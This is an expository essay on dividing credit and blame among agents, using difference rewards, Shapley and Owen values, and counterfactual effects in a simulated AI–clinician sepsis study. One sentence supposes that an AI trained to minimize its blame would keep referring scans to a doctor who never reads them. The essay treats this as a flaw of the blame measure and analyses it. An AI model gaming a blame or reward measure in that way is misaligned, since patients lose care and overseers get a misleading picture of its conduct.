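Engineers have a similar problem when they train several learning agents together. The team usually earns a single reward, and an agent that receives all of it can hardly tell its own effect from everyone else's. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, instead rewarded each agent with the difference between the team's result and the result with that agent clamped, meaning held at a fixed value such as zero. They named this the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be if he had never existed. The more common name is now the difference reward. For agent $a$ it is

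$$D^a = r(s,\mathbf{u}) - r(s,(\mathbf{u}^{-a},c^a)),$$

where $r$ is the team's reward, $s$ is the state of the world, $\mathbf{u}$ is the list of all the agents' actions, $\mathbf{u}^{-a}$ is the same list without agent $a$, and $c^a$ is the fixed action put in its place. The agent can't influence the second term, so anything it does to raise its own reward raises the team's reward by the same amount. This is true whatever the fixed action is.

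Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer tested the idea on 168 agents who each choose one night a week to visit a bar. A night with $y$ visitors is worth $y e^{-y/6}$ to the group, a value that peaks at six visitors. If 24 come on the same night, the night is worth about 0.44. Splitting that equally gives each visitor 0.018, a small reward for coming. But with 23 visitors the night would have been worth 0.50, so each visitor's difference reward is about −0.06, and the agent learns to go on another night.

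When the agents received equal shares, they spread evenly over the week and earned about 3.25 in total. With difference rewards, six agents came on each of six nights and the other 132 crowded into the seventh. The total was 13.05, about the best that many agents can do. Agents who each received the whole team's reward took 6,500 weeks to do as well, more than 30 times as long as agents with difference rewards.

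Wolpert and colleagues clamp everything the agent affects to fixed values without working out how the rest of the system would have responded, so, as they acknowledge, the resulting history may be one that could never happen. This makes training easier because nobody has to model the response, but it is a poor way to judge an embedded system. In the clinic, it would mean setting the doctor's skill to an arbitrary value instead of asking what that skill would have been without the AI.

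The fixed value also affects how well the agents learn. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari simulated people choosing formats for their home music systems. Fixing a person's choice at "all formats" worked more than a hundred times better than fixing it at "no formats", even though "no formats" seems the more natural way to represent someone's absence.

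Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoided having to pick a fixed action. They compare what an agent did with the average of what it might have done:

$$A^a(s,\mathbf{u}) = Q(s,\mathbf{u}) - \sum_{u'} \pi^a(u'\mid\tau^a)\,Q(s,(\mathbf{u}^{-a},u')).$$

Here $Q$ is the team's expected total reward, and $\pi^a(u'\mid\tau^a)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $u'$ given what it has seen so far, $\tau^a$. The other agents' actions stay the same. Teams trained this way to fight battles in the computer game StarCraft did significantly better on average than teams trained by comparable methods.

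Suppose the doctor has missed a tumour, a catch is worth 1, and the AI flags such tumours 80% of the time. The average outcome is 0.8, so flagging the tumour scores 0.2 and staying silent scores −0.8. An AI that always flagged such tumours would score 0, because the outcome would always equal the average. This does no harm in training, where the score only has to show which actions to favour. But the score would be an absurd measure of what the AI does for the clinic, because the most reliable system would get no credit.

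### Averaging over every order of joining

Choosing a different fixed action does not solve the problem with giving each participant one number. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* that once participants interact, no assignment of one number to each can add up to the correct total for every group. In the clinic, the amounts each reader adds alone sum to 1.30, but together the readers add only 0.80.

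The sums do work if a participant's contribution may depend on who is already there. When the doctor joins first and the AI second, they add 0.60 and 0.20. In the opposite order, the AI adds 0.70 and the doctor 0.10. Both orders total 0.80. In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging over all the orders:

| Order of joining | Doctor adds | AI adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor, then AI | 0.60 | 0.20 |
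| AI, then doctor | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to 0.80. Under the simple equation for the clinic, each reader gets full credit for the tumours that only that reader can spot (20 for the AI and 10 for the doctor) and half the credit for the 50 that both can spot.

For any number of participants $n$, let $v(S)$ be the value that a coalition $S$, a subset of the participants, can achieve without the rest, with $v=0$ for the empty coalition. In the clinic this means subtracting the 0.10 that needs no reader. Participant $i$ then receives

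$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\big[v(B_R\cup\{i\})-v(B_R)\big],$$

where $R$ runs over the $n!$ possible orders of joining and $B_R$ is the coalition of those who join before $i$ in order $R$. The bracket is what $i$ adds on joining, and dividing the sum by $n!$ gives the average.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the value of the whole group.
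- **Symmetry:** two participants who would add the same to every coalition get the same share.
- **Dummy:** a participant who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if two games are combined by adding their values, a participant's share in the combined game is the sum of its shares in the two.

According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, Shapley himself listed three axioms because his first covers both efficiency and dummies. Researchers have since applied the rule far outside economics. For example, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) uses it to divide the effect of one action among the agents who respond later.

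### What moves the shares

The axioms settle how to divide the values of the coalitions, but those values depend on a reference state that someone has to choose. Suppose that a clinic without the new AI would use the older model, which catches 0.60 of tumours alone and 0.85 with the doctor. The new AI then adds 0.20 if it joins before the doctor and 0.05 if it joins after, so its Shapley value is 0.125. The doctor adds 0.25 or 0.10, which averages 0.175. The total to divide is only 0.30, because it excludes the tumours that the older model would catch alone. The AI's share is now smaller than the doctor's, though it was larger when theAI's absence meant no software at all.

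Adaptation also changes the division. If the doctor has come to depend on the AI and is out of practice, that alone raises the AI's share from 0.45 to 0.50 and lowers the doctor's from 0.35 to 0.30.

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose Shapley values as a training signal for teams of language models in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*. An absent agent can either do nothing or be replaced by a frozen reference model, and the clinic's figures suggest that this choice could matter a lot. They use Shapley values only when the team succeeds. When it fails, they look for the first error instead, because a failed run scores zero and its shares would have to add up to zero.

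The shares also depend on what counts as a participant. Suppose the AI is really two programs, one that cleans up the image and one that finds tumours in cleaned images, and each is useless without the other. The three participants can now join in six orders. In four of them the doctor joins before at least one of the programs and adds 0.60. In the other two the doctor joins last and adds 0.10. The doctor's share rises to about 0.433, and the two programs get about 0.183 each. Their combined share of 0.367 is 0.083 less than the AI's share as a single participant, although nothing in the clinic has changed.

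Duplicates have the opposite effect. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show this for prediction models, where Shapley values are a popular way to measure how much each input, or feature, contributes to a prediction. If one feature is an exact copy of another, counting it separately changes every feature's share, though the predictions stay the same. The same arithmetic applies to a clinic that installs a second copy of its AI. The doctor and the two copies each get about 0.267, so the copies together get 0.533. A vendor whose fee depended on its share could therefore earn more by installing a copy that never catches anything new.

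Owen values, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, solve this by grouping participants in advance. The average then includes only the orders in which the members of a group join one straight after another. With the two programs in one group, the doctor comes either before both or after both. The doctor's average is therefore 0.35 again, and the programs get 0.225 each, which restores the AI's total of 0.45. The same happens with the two copies. In general, a group's total under this rule equals the Shapley value it would have as a single participant, so splitting a participant into parts can't change anyone else's share.

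This only works once somebody has decided who belongs together, which the mathematics can't settle. Two programs from one developer are easy to group together. If the clinic bought them from different companies, each company might reasonably want to count as a separate participant, and then the doctor's share would be 0.433 after all. A contract can settle the grouping in advance.

### Sharing credit and choosing what to do

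The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) against using shares of credit to decide what to do. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and four people must stand on a platform to raise the lift that will save them. A rescuer could be one of the four, or could save ten other people alone elsewhere, in which case a fifth person would step in at the mine. If each of the four gets an equal share of the credit, joining them is worth 25 lives, which is more than ten. But 110 people survive if the rescuer goes elsewhere, compared with 100 if the rescuer joins the four.

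Counting equal shares can also lead a rescuer to leave when they are needed. In another version of the case, nobody can replace the rescuer, who could instead save 50 people elsewhere. The rescuer's equal share of the miners saved is still 25, so a rescuer trying to maximize credit would leave, and 50 people would survive instead of 100. Parfit concluded that the rescuer should consider how the choice changes the total number saved, not their share of it.

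Shapley values don't avoid the problem. In the first version, any four of the five available people can save the miners, so by symmetry each has a Shapley value of 20 lives, which is still more than ten. In the second version, all four people are necessary and each has a Shapley value of 25 lives, which is still less than 50.

Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster, defended Shapley values in *Shapley values: Better than counterfactuals*, a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The forum's readers often try to estimate how much good a donation or project does, usually by asking what would have happened without it. Sempere objects that the answers don't add up when several people are involved. If two charities are both needed to save 100 lives, each gets credit for all 100, but if either would have been enough, neither gets credit for any. Newton and Leibniz worked out calculus independently,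 so by this test neither contributed much to its invention. Shapley values credit each charity with 50 lives in both cases, and would divide the credit for calculus equally.

Sempere seems right about dividing credit, and Parfit about making choices. Their positions conflict only if the same number must be used for both. Parfit also recognized that looking at one act at a time can miss what people achieve together. If all five rescuers stand on the platform, no single rescuer makes a difference, yet together they save a hundred people. He thought people should consider what they do together as well as what each does alone.

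The clinic's budget shows how both kinds of number can mislead. Suppose the AI and the doctor each cost as much as it would take to catch 25 tumours in 100 by other means, and the doctor is in practice. The Shapley values are 0.45 and 0.35, both above 0.25, which seems to justify keeping both. The leave-one-out effects are 0.20 and 0.10, both below 0.25, which seems to justify cutting either. If two managers each cut one without consulting the other, the clinic loses 0.80 to save 0.50. Comparing the four possible clinics gives the right answer:

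| Who reads the scan | Chance of a catch | After subtracting the cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Doctor alone | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| AI alone | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Doctor and AI | 0.90 | 0.40 |

On these figures, the clinic should keep only the AI. A leave-one-out effect is the right measure for a single decision when everything else stays the same, but here the value of each cut depends on whether the other is made.

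Kumar and colleagues make the related point that a feature in a prediction model can have a large positive Shapley value even when raising it would lower the score. In their example a person's score is $2-(x-1)^2$, $x$ averages 0 across people, and this person has $x=1$. The Shapley value of $x$ is 2, the whole difference between this person's score and the average score of 0. The score is already at its maximum, so any change in $x$ would lower it, but somebody who saw the large positive value might try to raise $x$ further.

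### Blame for what a group did

Dividing blame involves the same arithmetic, but nobody may seem to deserve any. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each is nearly certain that at least ten others will overfish, so each does too, and the fish die out. A test that considers one fisherman at a time assigns each almost no blame, because none could have changed much alone.

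Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the group. They ask how much the members could have lowered the chance of the outcome by coordinating, and reduce the blame if coordination would have been costly. For a given alternative, the group's degree of blame is

$$\delta \times \frac{M-\max(\Delta c,\,0)}{M},$$

where $\delta$ is the fall in the chance of the outcome, $\Delta c$ is the extra cost, and $M$ sets how far cost counts as an excuse. The group's blame is the largest value that any feasible alternative gives. Suppose the fishermen could have installed sensors that cut the chance of collapse from 1 to 0.2, at an extra cost of 25 with $M=100$, and had no better option. The group's blame is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If the fishermen shared no language and couldn't coordinate at all, it would be close to zero.

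The Shapley value then divides the group's blame among its members. If the fishermen are interchangeable, each gets 0.006. Friedenberg and Halpern justify the rule with a theorem that the economist Peyton Young proved in 1985, which shows that only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity here means that if a person contributes at least as much to the blame of every group in one situation as in another, that person can't receive less blame in the first.

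In a more detailed example, a committee of seven rejects a bill that everyone wants to pass, because five members vote no for reasons of their own. One of the five believed that each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes, that pressure from colleagues could raise those chances at some cost, and that changing her own vote would cost her a further 2,000. The group's blame is about 0.39 and hers is 0.073. If changing her vote had cost only 500, her blame would rise to 0.120 and the group's would stay the same. If she had thought pressure was less effective, the group's blame would fall to 0.317, but hers would rise slightly, to 0.079, because her own vote matters more when the group has fewer good options.

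All these figures depend on one member's beliefs. Figures based on different members' beliefs need not add up to any single total, so someone must choose one set of beliefs before dividing blame between a human and an AI this way. Friedenberg and Halpern allow using the beliefs that society thinks a reasonable agent should have, which may be the only practical choice for software.

This approach works well when copies of an AI all do the same harm and no single copy makes a difference. If the developer can change every copy at once and no copy can change itself, the copies are dummies (players that contribute nothing to the outcome), so the developer gets all the blame.

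*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses a stricter reference state, in which everyone outside a coalition does whatever would best prevent the harm. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, the first car would still have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The chance of a crash is 1 if neither brakes, 0.6 if only the second brakes, 0.2 if only the first brakes, and 0.12 if both do. The Shapley values are 0.64 for the first car and 0.24 for the second, which add up to 0.88. The other 0.12 was unavoidable. The first car is more responsible because its braking would have been more likely to prevent the crash.

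### Does it blame whoever does the most?

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin object that Shapley values assign more blame to agents who contribute more to a task. They cite Kumar and colleagues for this, but that paper is about the features of prediction models, not blame. Their objection is still reasonable. Suppose that of 100 patients with tumours, an AI reads the scans of 90 and a doctor reads those of the other ten. The AI misses 18 tumours (20%) and the doctor misses three (30%). Compared with a reader who never makes mistakes, the AI gets 18 of the 21 units of blame, even though it misses a smaller share of the tumours it checks.

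But this result comes from the reference state, not the Shapley formula. If each reader is compared with the other, the AI gets no blame, because the doctor would have missed 27 of the AI's 90 tumours, more than the AI did. The doctor gets one unit of blame, because the AI would have missed two of the doctor's ten tumours instead of three. A clinic that wants to know who reads badly should use this second comparison or compare error rates.

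Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, found a fault that is harder to explain away. They measure a group's blame by how much better the team would have done if that group had acted as well as possible while everyone else carried on as before. Under this measure, the Shapley value can give an agent more blame after it changes its behaviour in a way that improves the team's result. An invented case shows how. An AI can refer ten doubtful tumours to the doctor or decide them itself, and the doctor can read the referrals or ignore them. These are the numbers caught:

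| | Doctor ignores referrals | Doctor reads referrals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI refers | 0 | 10 |
| AI decides | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the doctor ignores referrals. If the AI refers, the team catches none of the ten tumours. The AI alone could have improved this by one, the doctor alone by ten, and both together by ten, so the AI's blame is 0.5 and the doctor's is 9.5. If the AI decides instead of referring, the team catches one. Neither could have done better alone, but together they could have caught nine more, so each gets 4.5. The AI's blame therefore rises from 0.5 to 4.5 even though the team catches one more tumour.

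This is partly reasonable because the AI abandoned the only approach that could have caught all ten. But an AI trained to minimize its blame would learn to keep sending scans to a doctor who never looks at them. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a method that avoids this problem but leaves some blame unassigned. They also examine the Banzhaf index, which averages what a participant adds over all coalitions, weighted equally, instead of over all orders. This index may assign too much blame in total. When the clinic's AI counts as two programs, they get 0.45 between them and the doctor gets 0.475, for a total of 0.925 instead of 0.80.

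Leaving some blame unassigned may not be a defect. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss the philosopher David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to the taste of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine and can't be divided among them. On this view, a group can be to blame even though the blame doesn't divide among its members, so the efficiency axiom is false. The clinic example has a mild form of this problem: it is a fact that both readers could spot the same 50 tumours, but the decision to credit each reader with 25 comes from the symmetry axiom. A court or an employer that has to pay somebody may still need such a rule.

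### Lessons from explaining predictions

Kumar and colleagues also question the axioms. They quote the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who call additivity "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". It is often unclear why the sum of two games should matter. Young's theorem partly addresses this objection, since it yields the same formula without assuming additivity. It assumes strong monotonicity instead, which people can at least recognize as fair, although it still means that a participant's share may depend only on what that participant adds to each coalition.

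The formula also leaves out differences that people might care about. Kumar and colleagues show that if a model multiplies several independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the prediction, whatever its value. Likewise, the clinic's two programs get equal shares even if one took ten years to develop and the other took an afternoon. This seems acceptable for measuring contribution, because each program is useless without the other, but payment for effort needs a separate measure.

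Kumar and colleagues also give the example of beetles that grow long wings at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. When people explain the long wings of a beetle with both mutations, they tend to mention the temperature, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. Kumar and colleagues conclude that dividing the outcome among all three conflicts with how people explain things. But the Shapley value does favour the temperature, giving it 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) describes a similar case in which Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility does worse than this. The first and third of three players are jointly responsible, and so are the second and third, but all three players get a degree of 1/2 even though the third belongs to both pairs.

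*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that a feature with no relevance to a prediction can get a share while a relevant one gets zero. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that this happens partly because the calculation includes sets of features it should leave out. Owen values already leave out some orders of joining, and Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye and colleagues to count only orders in which causes come before their effects. But the result can depend on which orders are left out. If the clinic counts only the order in which it hired the doctor and then bought the AI, the doctor gets 0.60 and the AI gets 0.20. With the reverse order, the AI gets 0.70 and the doctor gets 0.10.

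Most of these criticisms are weaker when the participants are people and programs. A doctor and an AI can each read scans alone, so the clinic could measure all four of its coalitions in a trial. A feature can't make a prediction by itself, so an analyst has to invent values for the missing features and may end up testing the model on combinations that never occur. Kumar and colleagues cite work showing that a developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates in real cases but behaves well on the artificial ones, so that its explanations look fair.

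Shapley values are hard to estimate when the participants have adapted to one another. A clinic that has used its AI for five years sees the doctor and the AI work together every day, but it has no recent record of either working alone. The number of possible coalitions also doubles with each new participant, so a team of 20 has more than a million. For a large embedded system, a Shapley value therefore depends mostly on estimates of how teams that never existed would have performed.

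## Tracing one action through later responses

In the clinic example, each reader looks at a scan once and the case is over. But many AI systems work alongside people for days or weeks, and each side reacts to what the other has done. Suppose the AI overlooks a faint shadow on a scan in January. If it had flagged the shadow, the doctor would have ordered another scan in March, and the AI would have read that one too. Changing the January output changes these later steps, and much of the benefit of flagging the shadow might come from them.

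People often act only because of what somebody else did earlier, so holding everyone's later actions fixed is simple but can mislead. In Halpern's example, an assassin poisons a cup only because the bodyguard has added an antidote. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, propose a definition of actual causation that accounts for the information each agent acted on. They compared definitions on a card game in which the agents took 12 actions in total. By their standard, the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition mishandled at least two of those actions in most games. Correcting such problems changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50% to 112% in total, depending on the formula used.

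### The total effect of one decision

Triantafyllou and colleagues let the later actions change and then work out where the effect came from. Their main example is a simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, adapted from Oberst and Sontag's *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019). In each round, an AI recommends one of eight combinations of antibiotics, mechanical ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). A simulated clinician accepts the recommendation or overrides it. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier. The AI learned from a version of the simulator that overstates the effect of antibiotics and understates that of vasopressors, so the clinician sometimes has good reason to override it.

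In one run, the treatment failed. At step 10 the AI had recommended antibiotics with ventilation, and the clinician had agreed. To find out what would have happened with vasopressors instead of ventilation, Triantafyllou and colleagues apply abduction, action and prediction to the record of the run, and let the patient, the AI and the clinician all respond to the changed decision. The result is the total counterfactual effect,

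$$\text{TCFE} = E[Y_{a'} \mid \tau] - Y(\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is the record of the run, $Y(\tau)$ is the actual outcome (here 0, for failure) and $Y_{a'}$ is the outcome after the alternative action $a'$. Overriding the AI would have saved the patient with a likelihood of 82%, so the effect is 0.82.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) point out in *Agent-Specific Effects* that a large total effect doesn't prove that the alternative action was better in itself. Suppose an AI recommends a mediocre drug, the clinician accepts the recommendation, and the patient dies. If the AI had recommended an obviously dangerous drug, the clinician might have rejected it and prescribed the right one. Recommending the dangerous drug would then have a large total effect on survival, but it would be absurd to blame the AI for not recommending it.

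### Separating the agents from the patient

Triantafyllou and colleagues split the 0.82 by adding a mixed version of the run. The treatment at step 10 stays as it was, but from then on the AI and the clinician make the choices they would have made if the patient had received vasopressors.

| Version of the run | Treatment at step 10 | Later choices | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual | Ventilation | As they were | 0 |
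| Mixed | Ventilation | As they would have been after vasopressors | 0.374 |
| Counterfactual | Vasopressors | As they would have been after vasopressors | 0.820 |

The step from 0 to 0.374 is the total agent-specific effect, the part that travels through the agents' later choices. The remaining 0.446 travels through the patient's state. Triantafyllou and colleagues calculate this part backwards, as the change from the counterfactual run to the mixed one, and call the resulting −0.446 the reverse state-specific effect. Their formula therefore subtracts it:

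$$0.82 = 0.374 - (-0.446).$$

Changing the treatment while holding all later choices at their actual values measures the state's part directly. This gives the ordinary state-specific effect, but that effect and the agents' part may not add up to the total effect. Suppose two drugs save a patient only when given together, and the clinician gives the second only after the first. Changing only the treatment has no effect, and neither does changing only the later choices, although the total effect is 1.

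The formula of Triantafyllou and colleagues does add up in this case, but it assigns the whole effect to the patient's state. If they had changed the treatment first and the later choices second, it would have assigned the whole effect to the agents. The Shapley value removes this dependence on order by averaging, but they use it only within the agents' part. Some of the 0.446 may therefore be a benefit that needed the agents' cooperation.

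A second experiment shows that two decisions can have the same total effect, divided differently between the environment and the agents' later actions. Two programs carry objects across a grid, following instructions from a language model, the planner. In the actual run, both deliver pink objects. If one carrier picks up a green object against instructions, the planner redirects it to the green delivery point. In one simulated rerun, this raised the team's total score from 183.2 to 199.0, because the points saved on the new route outweighed the green object's lower value. Part of this effect comes through the environment and part through the carrier's later moves. If the planner instead orders the carrier to pick up the green object, the total effect is the same, but all of it comes through the carrier, because the planner can't move anything itself.

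### Dividing the agents' part

The next task is to divide the joint effect of 0.374 between the AI and the clinician. The clinician-specific effect comes from a run that keeps the actual treatment at step 10 and the AI's actual recommendations, but has the clinician make the later choices they would have made after vasopressors. The AI-specific effect comes from a run with the two roles swapped. The Shapley formula uses these two effects and the joint effect as coalition values to calculate the AI's and the clinician's shares.

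The clinician's choices in this calculation have to come from a world where the AI is also free to respond. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2023) show that a simpler method gives wrong results. It holds the AI's later recommendations and the treatment's direct effect fixed, then lets the clinician react. The patient's condition never changes in that calculation, so it would show no effect transmitted through a clinician who takes over whenever the patient is critical, whatever the AI recommends. If the condition is allowed to change, the calculation can wrongly show an effect transmitted through a clinician who never overrides the AI.

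In the sepsis run, the AI gets the larger share of the 0.374. The shares matter for blame because, as in Friedenberg and Halpern's approach, a person's blame depends on what they could have predicted. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician should be able to predict how a treatment affects the patient, but perhaps not how the AI would respond, especially if the clinician has never worked with the current version. They therefore leave out the AI's share, and the clinician gets 73.5% of the blame. Working back from that figure, the AI's share is about 0.217 and the clinician's about 0.157:

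$$\frac{0.446+0.157}{0.820} \approx 0.735.$$

The missing 26.5% reflects what the AI would have done after step 10, not its share of the blame for recommending ventilation. To judge that recommendation, an analyst would have to repeat the calculation and vary the AI's action instead. A clinician who has used the same system for five years can probably predict its responses, and would then get close to 100% of the blame for the same decision.

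*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a stricter test, under which people are responsible only if they could have taken an action that guaranteed prevention, whatever everyone else did. This avoids having to predict later responses. But it would not hold the clinician responsible for declining to use vasopressors, because the drugs still left an 18% chance of failure. That seems too lenient when the drugs were so likely to work.

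### How trust changes the division

In a wider test, Triantafyllou and colleagues generated 600 failed runs and tried every alternative action in each. They kept the 8,728 alternatives with a total effect of at least 0.8. When the clinician-specific and AI-specific effects were measured separately, their sum differed from the joint effect by up to 95%, while the Shapley shares always added up to the joint effect.

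They also varied how much the clinician trusted the AI. With more trust, the clinician overrode fewer recommendations, and less of the effect came through the clinician's choices. With complete trust, none of it did, and the AI accounted for the agents' entire share of the effect. Triantafyllou and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2023 and suggested that it could help estimate a clinician's trust from treatment records.

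Much of the apparent benefit of a better AI recommendation can come from the clinician's reaction to it, even when the clinician is fairly trusting. In the 2023 test, with trust set at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly 40% of the AI's alternative actions with a total effect above 0.8 had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. This figure covers only actions that would probably have turned a failure into a success, which are not typical. The simulated clinician also had the same level of trust whatever the patient's condition, which is unlikely in a real hospital.

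The effects attributed to an embedded AI system can change over time even if its software stays the same. If the doctors at a clinic trust their AI more each year, its share of later effects will grow even if neither its accuracy nor theirs changes.

### Two models that fit the same data

The 82% also depends on an assumption that no data can confirm. According to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a counterfactual about a past case refers to two worlds at once, but observational and experimental data describe one world at a time. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) shows that a model can specify the results of every intervention without determining counterfactuals.

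Oberst and Sontag illustrate this with four numbered outcomes. Suppose they stand for a patient who gets worse, stays the same, dies or recovers:

| Treatment | Worse | Same | Dead | Recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A patient received the actual treatment and stayed the same. In one model for working out what would have happened under the alternative, each patient has a hidden number between 0 and 1 that represents luck. The outcomes are laid along a line in the order of the table, each with a length equal to its probability. Under the actual treatment, "same" covers 0.25 to 0.50, so this patient's number must be in that range. Under the alternative, "same" covers 0 to 0.25 and "dead" covers 0.25 to 0.50, so the patient would have died.

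Another model swaps "dead" and "recovered" on the line. Under the alternative, "recovered" covers 0.25 to 0.75, so the same patient would have recovered. Both models reproduce every probability in the table, and no trial of the two treatments could show which is right. The range of 22% to 33% for the clinic's AI came from the same kind of uncertainty, but here the two models give opposite answers, each with certainty.

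Triantafyllou and colleagues get a single answer by assuming noise monotonicity. For every variable there must be an order of its values, written $\preceq$, such that more luck never leads to a lower value:

$$u_1 < u_2 \quad\text{implies}\quad f(x,u_1) \preceq f(x,u_2).$$

Here $u$ is the hidden number, $x$ stands for the earlier states and actions that affect the variable, and $f$ gives the variable's value. Both models of the patient satisfy this assumption, each with its own order, so the assumption determines the counterfactual only after someone has chosen an order. Since any order can reproduce the data, the choice has to be based on knowledge of how the illness works.

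In 2023, Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the consequences on a simpler task where they knew the correct order. Using a wrong order could cause large errors, although the exact reverse of the correct one caused relatively small errors. Nobody knows the correct order for the sepsis simulator, so they repeated the later study with five other randomly chosen sets of orders, and the average results stayed similar. This is good evidence for the pattern across thousands of actions, but much weaker evidence for the 82% in a single run, or for the 73.5% that depends on it, because changing the order can reverse one patient's outcome while barely changing the averages.

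### Reporting a range instead

An analyst can also report every answer that fits the data. For the patient who stayed the same, this is useless, because the chance of death under the alternative could be anything from 0 to 1, and so could the chance of recovery. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, narrow such ranges with two assumptions:

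- **Counterfactual stability**, which Oberst and Sontag introduced, allows the outcome to switch only to one whose probability has risen relative to that of the observed outcome. This rules out death, whose probability fell from 0.30 to 0.25 while that of "same" stayed at 0.25.
- **Counterfactual monotonicity** means that learning what happened can't make the observed outcome less likely in the counterfactual world, or make another possible outcome more likely. The chance of recovery is therefore at most 0.50.

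The patient would then have stayed the same with a probability of at least 0.50, which contradicts both of the earlier models. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, make yet another assumption. They draw fresh luck whenever the state or the action differs from what actually happened, so the patient simply faces the usual probabilities of the alternative treatment. The possible answers for this one patient are these:

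| Assumption | Dead | Same | Recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Noise monotonicity, "dead" before "recovered" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise monotonicity, "recovered" before "dead" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stability and counterfactual monotonicity | 0 | 0.50 to 1 | 0 to 0.50 |
| Fresh luck | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Lally and colleagues also allow for errors in the probabilities, which analysts usually estimate from limited data. In one grid test, the best policy was worth 333. From 10,000 simulated runs, they calculated average lower and upper bounds of 183 and 398. With a million runs, the bounds narrowed to 241 and 389. Perfect knowledge of the probabilities would still have left bounds of 249 and 387, so most of the remaining width came from not knowing the causal model.

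They then searched for the fewest past actions that needed to change for the expected result to reach a target, even under the least favourable model. In a run where the agent ended in a fire, changing one action would usually have avoided this, but reaching the goal required changing two. An analysis based on a single popular model often found too few changes. In the Frozen Lake test, its recommended changes scored −4.8 on average in the worst case, compared with 34.6 for changes based on the bounds. Someone using that model to assign blame might identify one decision as the mistake when changing it alone would not reliably have helped.

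Triantafyllou and colleagues mention bounds as an option for their method, but using them would sacrifice efficiency, which presumably means that the shares would no longer add up exactly. For a decision about one clinician's blame, a range that reflects the uncertainty seems worth that loss.

### Credit within one agent's actions

Li and colleagues use Shapley values to divide credit among the successive actions of a single agent, mainly to train it. In their basic example, the agent's first action leads to either a skill branch or a luck branch. On the skill branch, the last action earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. On the luck branch, a coin toss decides between 1 and 0 whatever the agent does. A good method should give the last action no credit on the luck branch, and should give the first action more credit for choosing skill than for choosing luck. None of the prominent earlier methods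 they examined did both.

The method replaces some of the actions with choices from a baseline policy and calculates how much the result would change. Suppose an agent chooses skill, makes the right last move and earns 1, and the baseline picks every action at random. Replacing only the first action lowers the expected result to 0.75, because the agent would end up on the luck branch half the time. Replacing only the last lowers it to 0.50, and so does replacing both. The Shapley values are 0.125 for the first action and 0.375 for the last, which add up to the 0.50 the agent gained over random play.

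The baseline again determines what gets the credit. In one game, an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in 13 steps. If the baseline is random play, all the steps get similar credit. If the baseline is a policy that already knows the shortest route but ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost none.

Agents trained with these credits learned more reliably than those trained with any of the other methods when rewards were noisy, though several of the other methods did as well or better without noise. Li and colleagues prove that their credits leave the best policy unchanged, so the fresh-luck assumption is harmless for training. It is less suitable for assigning blame, because once a treatment differs from the one actually given, the assumption discards what the patient's actual reaction revealed about how they would have responded to the alternative.

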